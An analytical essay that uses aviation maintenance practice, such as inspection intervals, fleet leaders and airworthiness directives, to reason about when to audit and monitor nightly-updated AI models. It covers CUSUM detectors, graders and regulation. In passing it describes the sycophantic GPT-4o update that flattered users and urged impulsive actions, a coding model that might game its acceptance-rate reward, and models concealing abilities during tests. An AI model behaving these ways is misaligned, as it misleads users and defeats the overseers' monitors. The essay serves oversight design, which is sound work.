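Many tasks have a threshold, which is the age at the first inspection, and a shorter repeat interval. For example, mechanics might first inspect part of a wing after 20,000 flights and then every 5,000. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Guide to Developing and Sustaining Preventive Maintenance Programmes* (2009) gives the two quantities behind this pattern for metal fatigue. The minimum life before a crack becomes detectable justifies the late start. The time a crack then takes to reach a critical length is the warning interval, which limits the time between later inspections.

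The nightly assistant has no comparable reason for a long threshold, because its first update is as likely to be harmful as its hundredth.

Both intervals also assume a certain range of use. EASA requires the manufacturer to state that range, and the intervals are valid only within it. An airline that flies its aircraft very little needs separate recommendations. Similarly, if an operator sets an audit interval for an assistant that answers customers' questions and later lets it issue refunds too, the assistant's use is outside the range the interval assumed, even if its weights haven't changed.

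### Starting short and learning from the oldest aircraft

The first intervals are guesses. EASA notes that the initial report is written "essentially in the absence of actual in-service experience", so it tends to be conservative. The U.S. Army Materiel Command's *Guide to Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1985) similarly attributes early caution to the fact that engineers may not yet understand how age affects reliability when they choose the tasks.

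Engineers then correct the guesses through age exploration, which means finding out from tests and service how a part's condition changes with age. Under the Ministry of Defence's definition, they rely on controlled tests and unplanned events for parts whose failure could endanger people, but can learn from ordinary operation for other parts. They may also dismantle a part that has reached its age limit in working order and judge whether it would have lasted longer.

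Since the aircraft in a fleet were built at different times, engineers can concentrate their inspections on the oldest, the "fleet leaders". If these are sound at 20,000 hours, an aircraft with 8,000 hours can probably wait. A single leader could be sound by chance, so engineers examine several. If one aircraft in ten develops a defect by a given age, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten leaders will have it, and a 90% chance with 22 leaders.

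This can save a lot of work. Nowlan and Heap report that United Airlines spent about 66,000 working hours on major structural inspections of the Boeing 747 before reaching an interval of 20,000 flight hours for the first heavy inspections. Under the older approach, it took more than 4 million working hours to reach the same interval on the Douglas DC-8, a smaller and simpler aircraft. Part of the 60-fold difference probably comes from what United had already learned from earlier jets, but it is hard to attribute all of it to that.

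The corrections continue for decades after an aircraft enters service. The Airbus A320 family entered service in 1988, and EASA's *Maintenance Review Board Report Airbus A320* (2022) is the report's 25th revision.

### The evidence for a longer interval

To lengthen an interval in the board's report, the manufacturer must show with 95% confidence, for each task, that the fleet will still perform acceptably. Its sample must include old and new aircraft and represent the places where the type flies. EASA also requires the manufacturer to count the checks that found no fault, because five dead detectors in 50 checks would be far more worrying than five in 50,000.

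Suppose the manufacturer wants to lengthen the detector check interval from 6,000 to 9,000 hours, and no more than 1% of detectors may be dead when mechanics test them. If the failure rate is constant, at most 0.67% may fail within 6,000 hours. To show this, the manufacturer needs about 450 checks without a failure, by the rule of three. A fleet of 450 aircraft with one detector each can provide that many in a single round of checks, which takes about 20 months. For the nightly assistant, 450 audits at one every 28 days would take more than 34 years.

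This calculation would fail if detectors started to wear out at 7,000 hours, because none would have been checked at that age. The manufacturer therefore has to record the interval each airline used. Data from airlines with longer intervals show how detectors hold up at higher ages, and data from fleet leaders can show the effects of wear that builds up over an aircraft's life.

Some tasks produce almost no evidence of this kind. Mechanics who grease a joint on schedule rarely find anything wrong, which could mean that the grease is working or that the joint needs it less often. At the 2025 meeting, industry representatives asked for better guidance on such tasks, and EASA's chair replied that regulators could hardly provide it if the industry did not share its data. An AI operator who filters harmful examples out of the nightly training data has the same problem, because clean audits do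 not show whether the filtering was necessary.

EASA's *Issue Paper 223* (2025) made the rules a little more flexible by letting manufacturers support a change with additional material such as test results and investigations, though they still need the service record. In 2024 EASA also proposed assessing each measure of use separately. Under this proposal, if a task is due after 6,000 hours or 24 months, evidence for a longer limit in hours would not justify a longer limit in months. Separate assessment would suit an AI audit that is due after a set number of updates or weeks, whichever comes first.

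Airlines also run their own reliability programmes. An airline counts events such as unplanned removals of a component, calculates the normal rate and sets an alert level above it. Engineers investigate when the rate crosses that level. They may shorten an interval, but they may also find that the cause is a bad batch of parts or a badly trained team.

Alert levels work poorly with a single unit. The assistant averages about 1.8 harmful changes a year. If its operator sets the alert at five a year, chance alone will trigger it in about 4% of years, which is tolerable. But if the true rate doubled, the alert would go off in only about 30% of years, even with perfect audits. An airline with 100 independent units and the same failure rate would expect about 180 events a year and would almost certainly detect a doubling.

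### Orders to inspect sooner

Evidence can also show that an interval is too long, in which case EASA tells manufacturers to shorten it. But according to a Canadian official at the 2023 meeting, US operators do not have to adopt changes to the board's report unless an airworthiness directive requires them. A directive is a legally binding order from the regulator to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, engine or part. After the engine failure on United flight 328, for example, the FAA used directives to require the shorter interval between thermal inspections of the fan blades.

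Directives can also require replacements or restrict use. The FAA (2025) found that more emergency floats on Leonardo AW169 helicopters needed replacing than an earlier order covered. Its new order kept the earlier requirement to replace certain floats and gave owners up to 24 months to replace the additional ones. In another order, the FAA (2025) prohibited reconnecting or installing two particular parts. Owners can comply in a different way if the agency approves it.

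The FAA can also ground aircraft. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight, and the next day the agency grounded 171 aircraft until mechanics had inspected them. The damaged aircraft was about two months old. The fault came from the factory, so studying the oldest aircraft would have given no warning. A harmful nightly update is more like this kind of fault than like metal fatigue.

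### Inspections after an event

Some events raise the chance of damage so much that mechanics inspect the aircraft without waiting for the next scheduled inspection. After a hard landing, which the pilot may report or the flight recorder may show, they examine the landing gear and the structure around it before the aircraft flies again. They usually look first for visible signs such as wrinkled skin or leaking fluid, and open up more of the structure only if they find any. After a lightning strike, they look for the points where the current entered and left, often near the nose, the wingtips or the tail.

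The parts that protect an aircraft from lightning also need scheduled checks, because their failure is hidden until lightning strikes. Some manufacturers have a separate plan for testing whether this protection lasts. At the 2023 meeting, EASA's representative objected that working groups sometimes justify leaving a maintenance task out of the report by citing such a plan, which certification does not require. An AI company that skips an audit because it plans to research the risk further likewise replaces a required check with an optional one.

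Changes to the aircraft also need approval. The regulator certifies a type design, and anyone making a major change to it must show that the changed aircraft still meets the rules. Engineers must also check whether the change affects the maintenance tasks. At the 2025 meeting, a representative of the aircraft maker Archer pointed out that even switching to a new lubricant means separating the records from before and after the switch. Likewise, if the assistant's operator changes the reward used in training, the clean nights under the old reward belong in a separate record.

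At the 2023 meeting, EASA also complained that manufacturers sometimes submit unfinished designs for analysis, which leads to repeated revisions. The board agreed on a rule to analyse only mature designs, but the design of an assistant that learns every night is never finished in this sense.

### Credit for onboard monitoring

Meissner and colleagues report that most scheduled tasks lead to no repair. Airlines would therefore like to replace some of these tasks with sensors, but regulators have been slow to allow this. Under MSG-3, analysts can consider health monitoring in place of a conventional task only if the failure is outside the two safety categories.

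The monitoring must also cover every cause of failure that the conventional task would find. If it covers only some, the analysts can combine the two in a hybrid task. At the 2023 meeting, Boeing's representative warned that the decision logic could lead analysts to a useless hybrid, in which sensors monitor the most reliable part while mechanics must still check the most critical one by hand. The monitor can also fail silently. When analysts rely on data from an aircraft's central maintenance computer, EASA requires them to consider a separate task to check that the computer works.

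By May 2025 regulators had approved reports for Boeing that included health monitoring, but Boeing thought it too early to judge the results. Airbus expected its first uses by the end of that year. An official from the United Arab Emirates described the approach as a scheduled task "with a continuous interval". Meissner and colleagues attribute part of the delay to a gap in the rules, which require monitoring to be effective but don't specify how to measure effectiveness. Airlines must also be able to opt out, so the old inspection remains as a fallback.

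### A thousand copies of one model

An airline fleet consists of similar aircraft of different ages, and most of their failures come one at a time. The copies of an AI model are all the same age and load the same weights, so they tend to fail together. Suppose the operator runs the assistant as 1,000 copies, each with a 1 in 200 chance of failing per night. If the copies failed independently, about five would fail every night. The operator would soon know the failure rate and what the failures look like, and the other 995 copies would keep working. With shared weights, all 1,000 fail together on about one night in 200. The average number of failures per night is the same in both cases, but in the second the operator learns almost nothing before all its users are affected.

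One audit covers every copy of a model, while an airline has to open up each aircraft separately. At the illustrative price of $20,000, auditing 1,000 copies costs $20 per copy. The saving is real only if the copies are the same in every way that matters. They may have different instructions, tools or languages, and Ristea and Mavroudis found that even a fixed model name could cover several configurations. The operator should confirm what each copy is running and include the main kinds of use in the audit.

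Aircraft share faults too, especially in software. In 2015 the FAA issued a directive on the Boeing 787 because a software counter in its generator control units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power and shut them down. The four main units ran the same software, so if they were all switched on together, they would fail together and the aircraft would lose all its AC power. The FAA ordered airlines to switch the power off at least every 120 days. It could set that limit because engineers knew exactly when the failure would come, but nobody can calculate when a language model's behaviour will change in a harmful way.

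### Substitutes for a fleet

Companies often release new software in stages. If the assistant's operator gave each new version to 1% of users for a week, a harmful change would cost about $100 a day that week instead of $10,000. Staged release works well for faults that users notice quickly. A silent fault would draw no complaints during the week and then reach everyone, so staging only delays it unless somebody audits the version in the meantime. The first users are also only a week ahead of the rest, while a fleet leader can be years ahead.

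The operator could create a larger lead by training one copy 28 nights ahead of the public version and auditing it every 28 days. If audits missed nothing, no harmful update would reach users. But every improvement would reach them 28 days late. If the operator instead saved up 28 nights of updates, audited them and released them together, the average delay would be half as long. With a leading copy, an assistant that learns from its users would also be learning from their conversations with a much older version. The leading copy therefore seems to have no advantage over releasing in batches.

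Successive versions are a better source of evidence, at least about the training process. If the operator has seen n clean nights, the rule of three puts the nightly risk below about 3/n. Using that upper limit as the failure rate in the square-root rule gives an audit interval of

T = √(2cn/(3k))

where c is the price of an audit and k the daily harm. For the assistant, T is about 9 days after 60 clean nights, 16 days after 200 and 28 days after 600. This is the aviation pattern of a short first interval that grows with the record, although it grows slowly, since doubling the interval takes four times as many clean nights. An operator that began at nine days and lengthened the interval in this way would hold about 36 audits in the first 600 nights, compared with 21 on a fixed 28-day schedule. After a major change to the training, the count of clean nights would start again from zero.

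The operator can also examine a saved checkpoint at any time while the current version keeps running, whereas an airline must remove a working component from service to take it apart. A few very thorough audits of old checkpoints could show what the routine audits had missed.

Operators could also pool their records. Twenty operators with similar nightly models would collect 600 nights of records in a month, but the average could hide large differences between operators. If 19 of them had one harmful change in 1,000 nights and the twentieth had one in 12, the average would still be about one in 200. Pooling is safer for learning what kinds of fault to look for. For instance, Cursor described how Composer's reward pushed it towards asking too many questions, and other makers of coding models could then check their own rewards for the same flaw.

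Public collections of AI incidents help with this, but they mostly contain failures that reached the press or that someone chose to submit. Nobody submits audits that found nothing, so the collections cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. Aviation's rule of counting checks without findings would therefore be worth copying, even among a small group of companies.

### Reports, groundings and approved designs

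US airlines must report a long list of defects, including false fire warnings, to the FAA within 96 hours, even if nobody was hurt. AI companies have narrower duties. Since January 2026 California has required developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A coding model that slowly stops editing code would fall under neither rule, although small defects of that kind make up most of an airline's reliability data.

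Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a provider to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, which is comparable to grounding a fleet. But no regulator routinely issues the equivalent of an airworthiness directive, which would tell everyone using a certain model to test for a newly discovered fault by a certain date. Such an order would be hard to write while customers cannot be sure which version they are using.

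Aviation also keeps manufacturers from setting the intervals alone. The FAA wants manufacturers, airlines and regulators to all take part, and at the 2023 meeting a consultant with long experience of the process warned that leaving it to manufacturers would compromise it. AI companies mostly choose their own audit schedules, and their customers rarely have a say. Copying the review boards would be hard, however. The Canadian official at the same meeting called the process labour-intensive and doubted that regulators had the staff to apply it fully to many new technologies.

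Speed is probably the greater obstacle. EASA expects regulators to approve urgent safety changes to the board's report within 15 days. In that time the nightly assistant would go through 15 versions, and Composer, at its fastest pace, would go through 72. A regulator could not review every version, so to approve AI designs in advance it would have to approve the training process and limit what that process may change.

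## Continuous monitoring and audits triggered by updates

Even if a regulator approves the training process, someone still has to detect any harmful model it produces. With audits every 28 days, a fault in the nightly assistant goes undetected for two weeks on average. The operator can shorten that delay without running many more audits. It can continuously monitor a cheap measurement of the model's behaviour, or audit the model whenever something makes a fault more likely, as airlines inspect an aircraft after a hard landing.

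### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose an automatic grader, usually another language model, reads the assistant's conversations and flags any that look harmful. It flags 1% of them while the assistant is sound and would flag 5.5% after a harmful change. A single flag is weak evidence of a change, because the grader also flags some of a sound assistant's conversations, so the operator needs a way to combine the evidence from many conversations.

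The usual method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain how it works. Each observation x gets a score

ℓ(x) = ln(f₁(x) / f₀(x))

where f₀(x) is the probability of that observation before the change and f₁(x) its probability afterwards. A flagged conversation scores ln(5.5/1), or +1.70, and an unflagged one scores ln(94.5/99), or −0.047. The detector adds each score to a running total W, which can't fall below zero:

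Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ))

It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b.

While the assistant is sound, a flag comes about once in 100 conversations, and 37 unflagged conversations are enough to cancel it, so W keeps returning to zero. After the change, a flag comes about once in 18 conversations, and W rises by 0.05 per conversation on average. Without the floor at zero, months of sound conversations would push W so low that it would take a long time to recover after a change.

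A simpler tool, the Shewhart chart, compares each new observation or batch with a fixed limit and ignores everything before it. It works well for large, sudden changes but doesn't use the evidence that builds up from small ones. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the average of a noisy measurement shifted by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations, which is too little to see on a plot. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 raised the alarm 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change sooner but also raised a false alarm at observation 112.

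### Delay and false alarms

Let A be the average number of observations between false alarms, and D the average score per observation after the change. D measures how much information each observation carries about the change, in units called nats. If the operator sets the threshold at ln A, then

delay ≈ ln A / D

because W has to climb to ln A in steps that average D. When false alarms are rare, no other method with the same false-alarm rate can be much faster. In the example D is 0.05 nats, so with one false alarm per million conversations the delay is 13.8/0.05, or about 280 conversations.

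If the assistant has a million conversations a day, that setting produces one false alarm a day. Reducing this to one a year increases the delay by only 43%, to about 390 conversations or 34 seconds of traffic, because the formula contains only the logarithm of A.

The delay depends much more on D. The table keeps one false alarm per million conversations and varies the share that the grader flags.

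| Flagged before the change | Flagged after | Information per conversation (nats) | Delay in conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.14 | 96 |
| 1% | 5.5% | 0.05 | 280 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.0039 | 3,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.000039 | 360,000 |

Grading every conversation may cost too much. At an illustrative one cent each, grading a million conversations a day costs $10,000, as much as the daily harm from a broken assistant. Grading a random 1% costs $100 a day and still detects the change in about 45 minutes, at a rate of one false alarm a year.

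This is far cheaper than relying on scheduled audits, where audits and undetected harm together cost $1,414 a day, but it works only for faults the grader can detect. If the grader detects half of all harmful changes, the operator still needs audits for the other half, which arrive once in 400 nights. The best audit interval then lengthens from 28 days to 40, and audits and undetected harm together cost about $1,000 a day. If the grader detects 90%, the best interval is 89 days and the cost is about $450 a day.

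### Detectors tested on language models

The formula assumes that observations are independent and that the operator knows their probabilities before and after the change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends change detection for deployed language models but notes that each observation may depend on earlier ones.

A detector raises the alarm later when it assumes the wrong probabilities. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies CUSUM within a single answer and counts how many tokens reach the user after the model starts making things up. A version that assumed bell-shaped distributions for its 33 measurements took 41 tokens to raise the alarm, while a better score that judged each token separately, without accumulating evidence, took 18. Accumulating evidence accounted for only about a quarter of the improvement over a simple linear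 score, so an operator should probably improve its grader before refining the statistics.

The results in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) are worse. The researchers developed detection rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. CUSUM detected the built-in drift in 6 of 18 dialogues with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. A simple threshold on another measure detected it in 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues without drift.

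Part of this failure came from the design, since the detector could not raise an alarm before turn 40 and the first change came at turn 34. A popular assistant produces far more data than a few dozen turns. The failure to transfer between models is more worrying for an operator that changes its model every night, because even a harmless update could shift the normal flag rate and make the detector's settings wrong.

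The grader can change too, especially if the operator rents it from another company. The operator can tell the two causes apart by regularly regrading a fixed set of old conversations. If the share of flags in that set rises, the grader has changed.

### Repairs on demand or by the calendar

*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compared monitoring with a maintenance schedule in simulations of an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along a runway. Either the camera degraded or the aircraft moved to an unfamiliar airport.

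The monitor trains a classifier to predict which of two samples is more recent. If nothing has changed, the classifier is right half the time on average. Each correct prediction multiplies a running total by 1.46, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.54. These factors average to one, so without a change the total's expected value stays constant, which makes it a martingale. The probability that it ever reaches the alarm level of 100 is then at most 1%. Thirteen correct predictions in a row are enough to reach that level. In practice, the alarm came after about 15 samples for a degraded camera and 22 for a new airport.

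Hindy and colleagues ran one monitor on the images and another on the aircraft's position and heading, so the first alarm also indicated the cause. Knowing the cause helped greatly with the repair. When a degraded camera raised the model's squared error from 0.17 to 0.885, general retraining reduced it only to 0.549, while replacing the camera reduced it to 0.175.

They then compared targeted repairs with a schedule that carried out every repair at a fixed interval, whether or not anything was wrong.

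| Average steps between shifts | Steps between scheduled repairs | Error with monitoring | Error with schedule | Crashes with monitoring | Crashes with schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.259 | 0.301 | 0 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.281 | 0.248 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.377 | 0.378 | 0 | 3.5 |

The schedule had the lower error only when repairs came twice as often as shifts. Even then the aircraft crashed almost four times in 1,000 steps, because a shift soon after a repair could cause a crash within 45 steps.

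The schedules were also badly chosen. With 45 steps of warning, NAVAIR's rule of two inspections per warning interval requires maintenance at least every 22 steps, but the shortest interval in the experiment was 50. Hindy and colleagues had also built each monitor for a fault they knew would occur. The experiment is therefore good evidence that monitoring beats a schedule with intervals longer than the warning, but weak evidence that it beats a well-chosen schedule or catches an unexpected fault.

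### When a change is worth acting on

Many operators retrain models on a fixed schedule. In *McUDI*, Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2024) instead waited until the most important input data had shifted before retraining models that predict computer failures. Accuracy was similar to that of periodic retraining, and engineers had to label 260,000 fewer examples for disk failures.

A detected shift does not necessarily justify the cost of retraining. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) tested drift detectors on electricity prices. One common detector triggered one retraining per run on average, whether retraining was expensive or cheap. With perfect knowledge of the future, the best choice was never to retrain when it was expensive and to retrain five or six times when it was cheap.

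Their own method forecasts how accurate the current model and a retrained one will be, then picks the option with the lower cost. It had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets, and its cost was 2% to 19% lower than that of a fixed schedule tuned on earlier data. The models were classifiers whose accuracy changed fairly predictably, so the results provide little evidence about sudden failures. They suggest that a well-tuned fixed schedule is tolerable for gradual drift.

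Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, puts the decision in one line: retrain when

P(shift) > cost of retraining needlessly / cost of failing to retrain

Unlike an ordinary drift alarm, which tests whether the data are surprising, this rule tests whether acting is worth the money. Katz suggests assuming a higher probability of a shift around product launches and policy changes. He also warns that the rule is less useful when a model updates almost continuously, because retraining is no longer a separate decision.

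The nightly assistant is close to that limit, but each audit is still a separate decision with a price. An extra audit is worthwhile if

P × k × s > c

where P is the probability that a harmful change is present, k the daily harm, s the number of days until the next scheduled audit and c the price of an audit. Halfway through a 28-day interval, P has to exceed $20,000/$140,000, or 14%. Ordinary updates have brought it to only about 7% by then, so the operator should wait. If the operator then changes the reward, and thinks the change has an 8% chance of causing harm, the total passes 14% and an audit is justified. Two days before the scheduled audit, no event would justify an extra one.

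This rule defines "a significant change" in measurable terms, but somebody still has to estimate the 8%. The rule also applies to the model that is already live. If the operator knows about a risky change in advance, auditing the new version before release avoids the harm.

### Two failures that users noticed

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began rolling back the update the next day. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the rollback was complete for free users by 29 April and was expected to reach paying users later that day.

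The update had passed its checks. Offline tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also said training had given too much weight to users' "thumbs up" ratings. Users' approval therefore influenced both the training and the trial, and people may well approve of flattery.

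The programmer Willison (2025) notes that this version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since launch, or about one every ten weeks. An audit before each major update would have been feasible, but it would have caught the model's sycophancy only if it had tested for it.

A few months later, Anthropic had problems that lasted longer. Three separate faults in the systems that serve its Claude models lowered the quality of some answers in August and September 2025. The table uses the repair dates from FAUN.dev's *Anthropic unveils three infrastructure bugs behind Claude's performance issues*.

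| Fault | Began | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 4 September; on two cloud platforms, 16 and 18 September |
| A misconfiguration corrupted some output | 25 August | 2 September |
| A compiler fault led to poor choices of words | About 25 August | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) says the decline at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic's tests had not captured what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. On 12 September, Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), announced that engineers had found the causes. The Decoder reports that Anthropic admitted it had taken too long to notice the faults.

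The weights had not changed, so auditing only after weight updates would have missed all three faults. Changes to servers, compilers and settings also have to trigger audits.

The routing fault also shows that the delay formula can greatly underestimate how long detection takes. The fault initially affected about 0.8% of requests to one model. Suppose a grader flags 5% of normal answers and half of the affected ones, so the flagged share rises from 5% to 5.36%. With a million answers a day and one false alarm a year, the formula gives a delay of about three and a half hours. The fault actually lasted a month on Anthropic's own service. Users' requests vary from day to day, and such a small rise is easy to mistake for that variation. Comparing the same requests on different servers would have removed most of the variation.

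### Products that learn from their users

Cursor's live monitoring detected Composer's drift towards clarifying questions, which tests before release had missed. The company also trains Tab, which suggests the next edit while a programmer types, on users' reactions, with a reward that depends on whether they accept the suggestions. In September 2025 the company said that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and that releasing a version and collecting data for the next took 1.5 to 2 hours. With that much traffic, monitoring could detect a small fall in the acceptance rate almost immediately.

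But the model is also trained to increase the acceptance rate. If it learned to make suggestions that programmers accept and later regret, the acceptance rate would rise and the monitor would show an improvement. An operator therefore needs at least one measurement that is not part of the reward, such as how many accepted edits are still in the code a week later.

Operators of other models have usually had more time. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 engineers who maintained models in areas such as finance and self-driving cars. Many tested a new model offline, then gave it to perhaps 1% of users and tested it again before a wider release. One engineer said the full process could take several months. When a model failed, the engineers often switched to an older or simpler one and added the failure to their tests. Teams that release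 every few hours can still take these steps, but they have to automate most of them.

A company that rents a model can run its own release checks. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti (2026) proposes that customers write down how the model may behave, group their tests by type of risk and block any update that fails. Chishti finds that targeted tests can reveal problems that overall scores hide. But customers can block an update only if the provider announces it and keeps the old version available.

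After a silent update, the customer first has to detect the change, for example by tracking next-word probabilities, as Chauvin and colleagues did. Of the 37 changes they suspected, 34 were in models whose weights are public. Two hosting companies they asked about the changes declined to give details, though one said it made changes regularly. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) develops similar tests that use few tokens, for customers who can see only the model's answers.

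If these tests detect about one change per endpoint per year, auditing after each change would cost a customer roughly $20,000 a year at the illustrative price, compared with $260,000 for audits every 28 days. This approach would fit Facchini's conclusion that changes to a model should trigger new audits. The customer would still need an occasional scheduled audit, because the tests can miss a slow change and the world can change while the model stays the same.

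### Audits at three speeds

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most developed proposal for combining these methods. It recommends thorough audits at regular intervals for things that change slowly, such as a company's governance and safety culture. Major events, such as a new release or serious incident, would trigger separate reviews. Automated monitoring would run continuously on whatever changes fastest, such as the model's behaviour and configuration.

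They also want each audit finding to include the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. If a finding about a model that learns every night depends on unchanged weights, it lapses after one day. A more practical condition might be that the reward and the data sources stay the same and the grader flags fewer than 2% of conversations.

Brundage and colleagues do not give numerical intervals. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares annual, half-yearly, quarterly, event-driven and continuous audits. More frequent audits keep the findings current but take more time from the teams that build and test the models. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit could be three releases out of date before the next audit.

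They judge that findings about a model itself go out of date fastest, because new ways to misuse it keep appearing, while findings about governance last longest. Model audits are also the most expensive and disruptive. Under the square-root rule, if one audit costs four times as much as another and the faults it looks for arrive four times as often, the two effects cancel and the best interval is the same for both. The total daily cost is four times as high. A company can therefore have good reason to audit its model no more often than its governance, even though the model changes faster, unless it finds a cheaper way to test the model.

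### Intervals and triggers in current rules

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, combines scheduled reviews with reviews triggered by events. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess their safety framework at least every 12 months. For their most capable models, they must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the report's case for accepting the risk, it must update the report before releasing the change. Between full evaluations, companies run lighter ones at trigger points that they define themselves, for example by time or by the amount of training.

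California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to review their safety framework at least once a year. They must also publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. The law does not specify how many updates make a model substantially modified. Every three months by default, developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

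None of these rules would set an audit schedule for the nightly assistant, because they apply to the largest developers and mainly concern catastrophic risks. Even if the assistant's operator adopted the six-month interval, the chance of at least one harmful change between consecutive reports would be about 60%.

Company frameworks have moved between triggered and scheduled reviews. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning. The 2026 version instead commits the company to a risk report every three to six months.

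Many of the triggers in such frameworks are vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from established risk management, and gave them between 8% and 34%. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" an important step or would take it "as appropriate", which makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a trigger was met. This matters legally in California, where a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

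Testing at calendar intervals is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing that the risk has grown. A company can't wait until it notices a jump in a model's abilities to test again, because it needs tests to notice the jump. Stelling and colleagues point out that abilities may grow quickly and unpredictably. A model might also conceal an ability during a test. And the risk can grow while the model's own abilities stay the same, if people build better tools around it or find new ways to attack it.

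### Changes too small to trigger an audit

Many updates that are each too small to trigger an audit can add up to a large change. A release check that compares each version only with the previous one can miss this change for the same reason.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (Heinrichs, 2023) proposes a method in which the operator chooses a baseline, such as 95% accuracy, and a tolerable deviation, such as one percentage point. The monitor raises an alarm only when there is good evidence that the model has deviated from the baseline by more than this tolerance. Without a tolerance, an operator with enough data would detect a fall from 95% to 94.99% and might pay for an unnecessary repair. The method also accounts for the false alarms that build up with repeated testing. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run daily, would produce about 18 false alarms a year.

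An operator who recalibrates its detector after every update loses this protection, because each small decline becomes part of the new baseline. But after enough harmless updates, the detector's old settings may no longer suit the model. A reasonable compromise is to recalibrate only after the current version has passed a full audit.

### Faults that nobody measures

A monitor checks only what its designers chose to measure. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) propose that auditors treat audits as continuous statistical checks on whether a system violates stated limits. They acknowledge that this requires an agreed definition of a violation. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its developer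 replied that its risk scores were equally accurate for both groups. A continuous monitor could have supported either side, depending on which measure it used.

Definitions of safety are often even less precise. A grader can look for known types of harm, but it is unlikely to flag a type that nobody has described to it. This is the main reason to keep some open-ended human audits, even if the monitor has flagged nothing for months. When such an audit finds a new kind of fault, the operator can add it to the grader's instructions.

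### Harm before the rollback

Rolling back an update ends the fault but does not undo the harm to people who have already acted on the model's bad advice. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and the sycophantic version was in service for about three days before the rollback began.

The delay after an alarm can matter more than the delay before it. With a million conversations a day, a CUSUM detector that grades all of them would detect the illustrative fault after about 18 more flagged conversations than usual. If an engineer then takes an hour to confirm the alarm and approve a rollback, that hour adds about 1,900 more. The operator can avoid most of these by rolling back automatically and investigating afterwards. At one false alarm a year, this does little harm, because a needless rollback loses at most what the model has learned since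 the last sound version, and the operator can restore the newer version once an audit clears it.

The operator should also keep the flagged conversations. After a rollback, they are the best record of who received harmful answers, and the operator can use them to contact those people.
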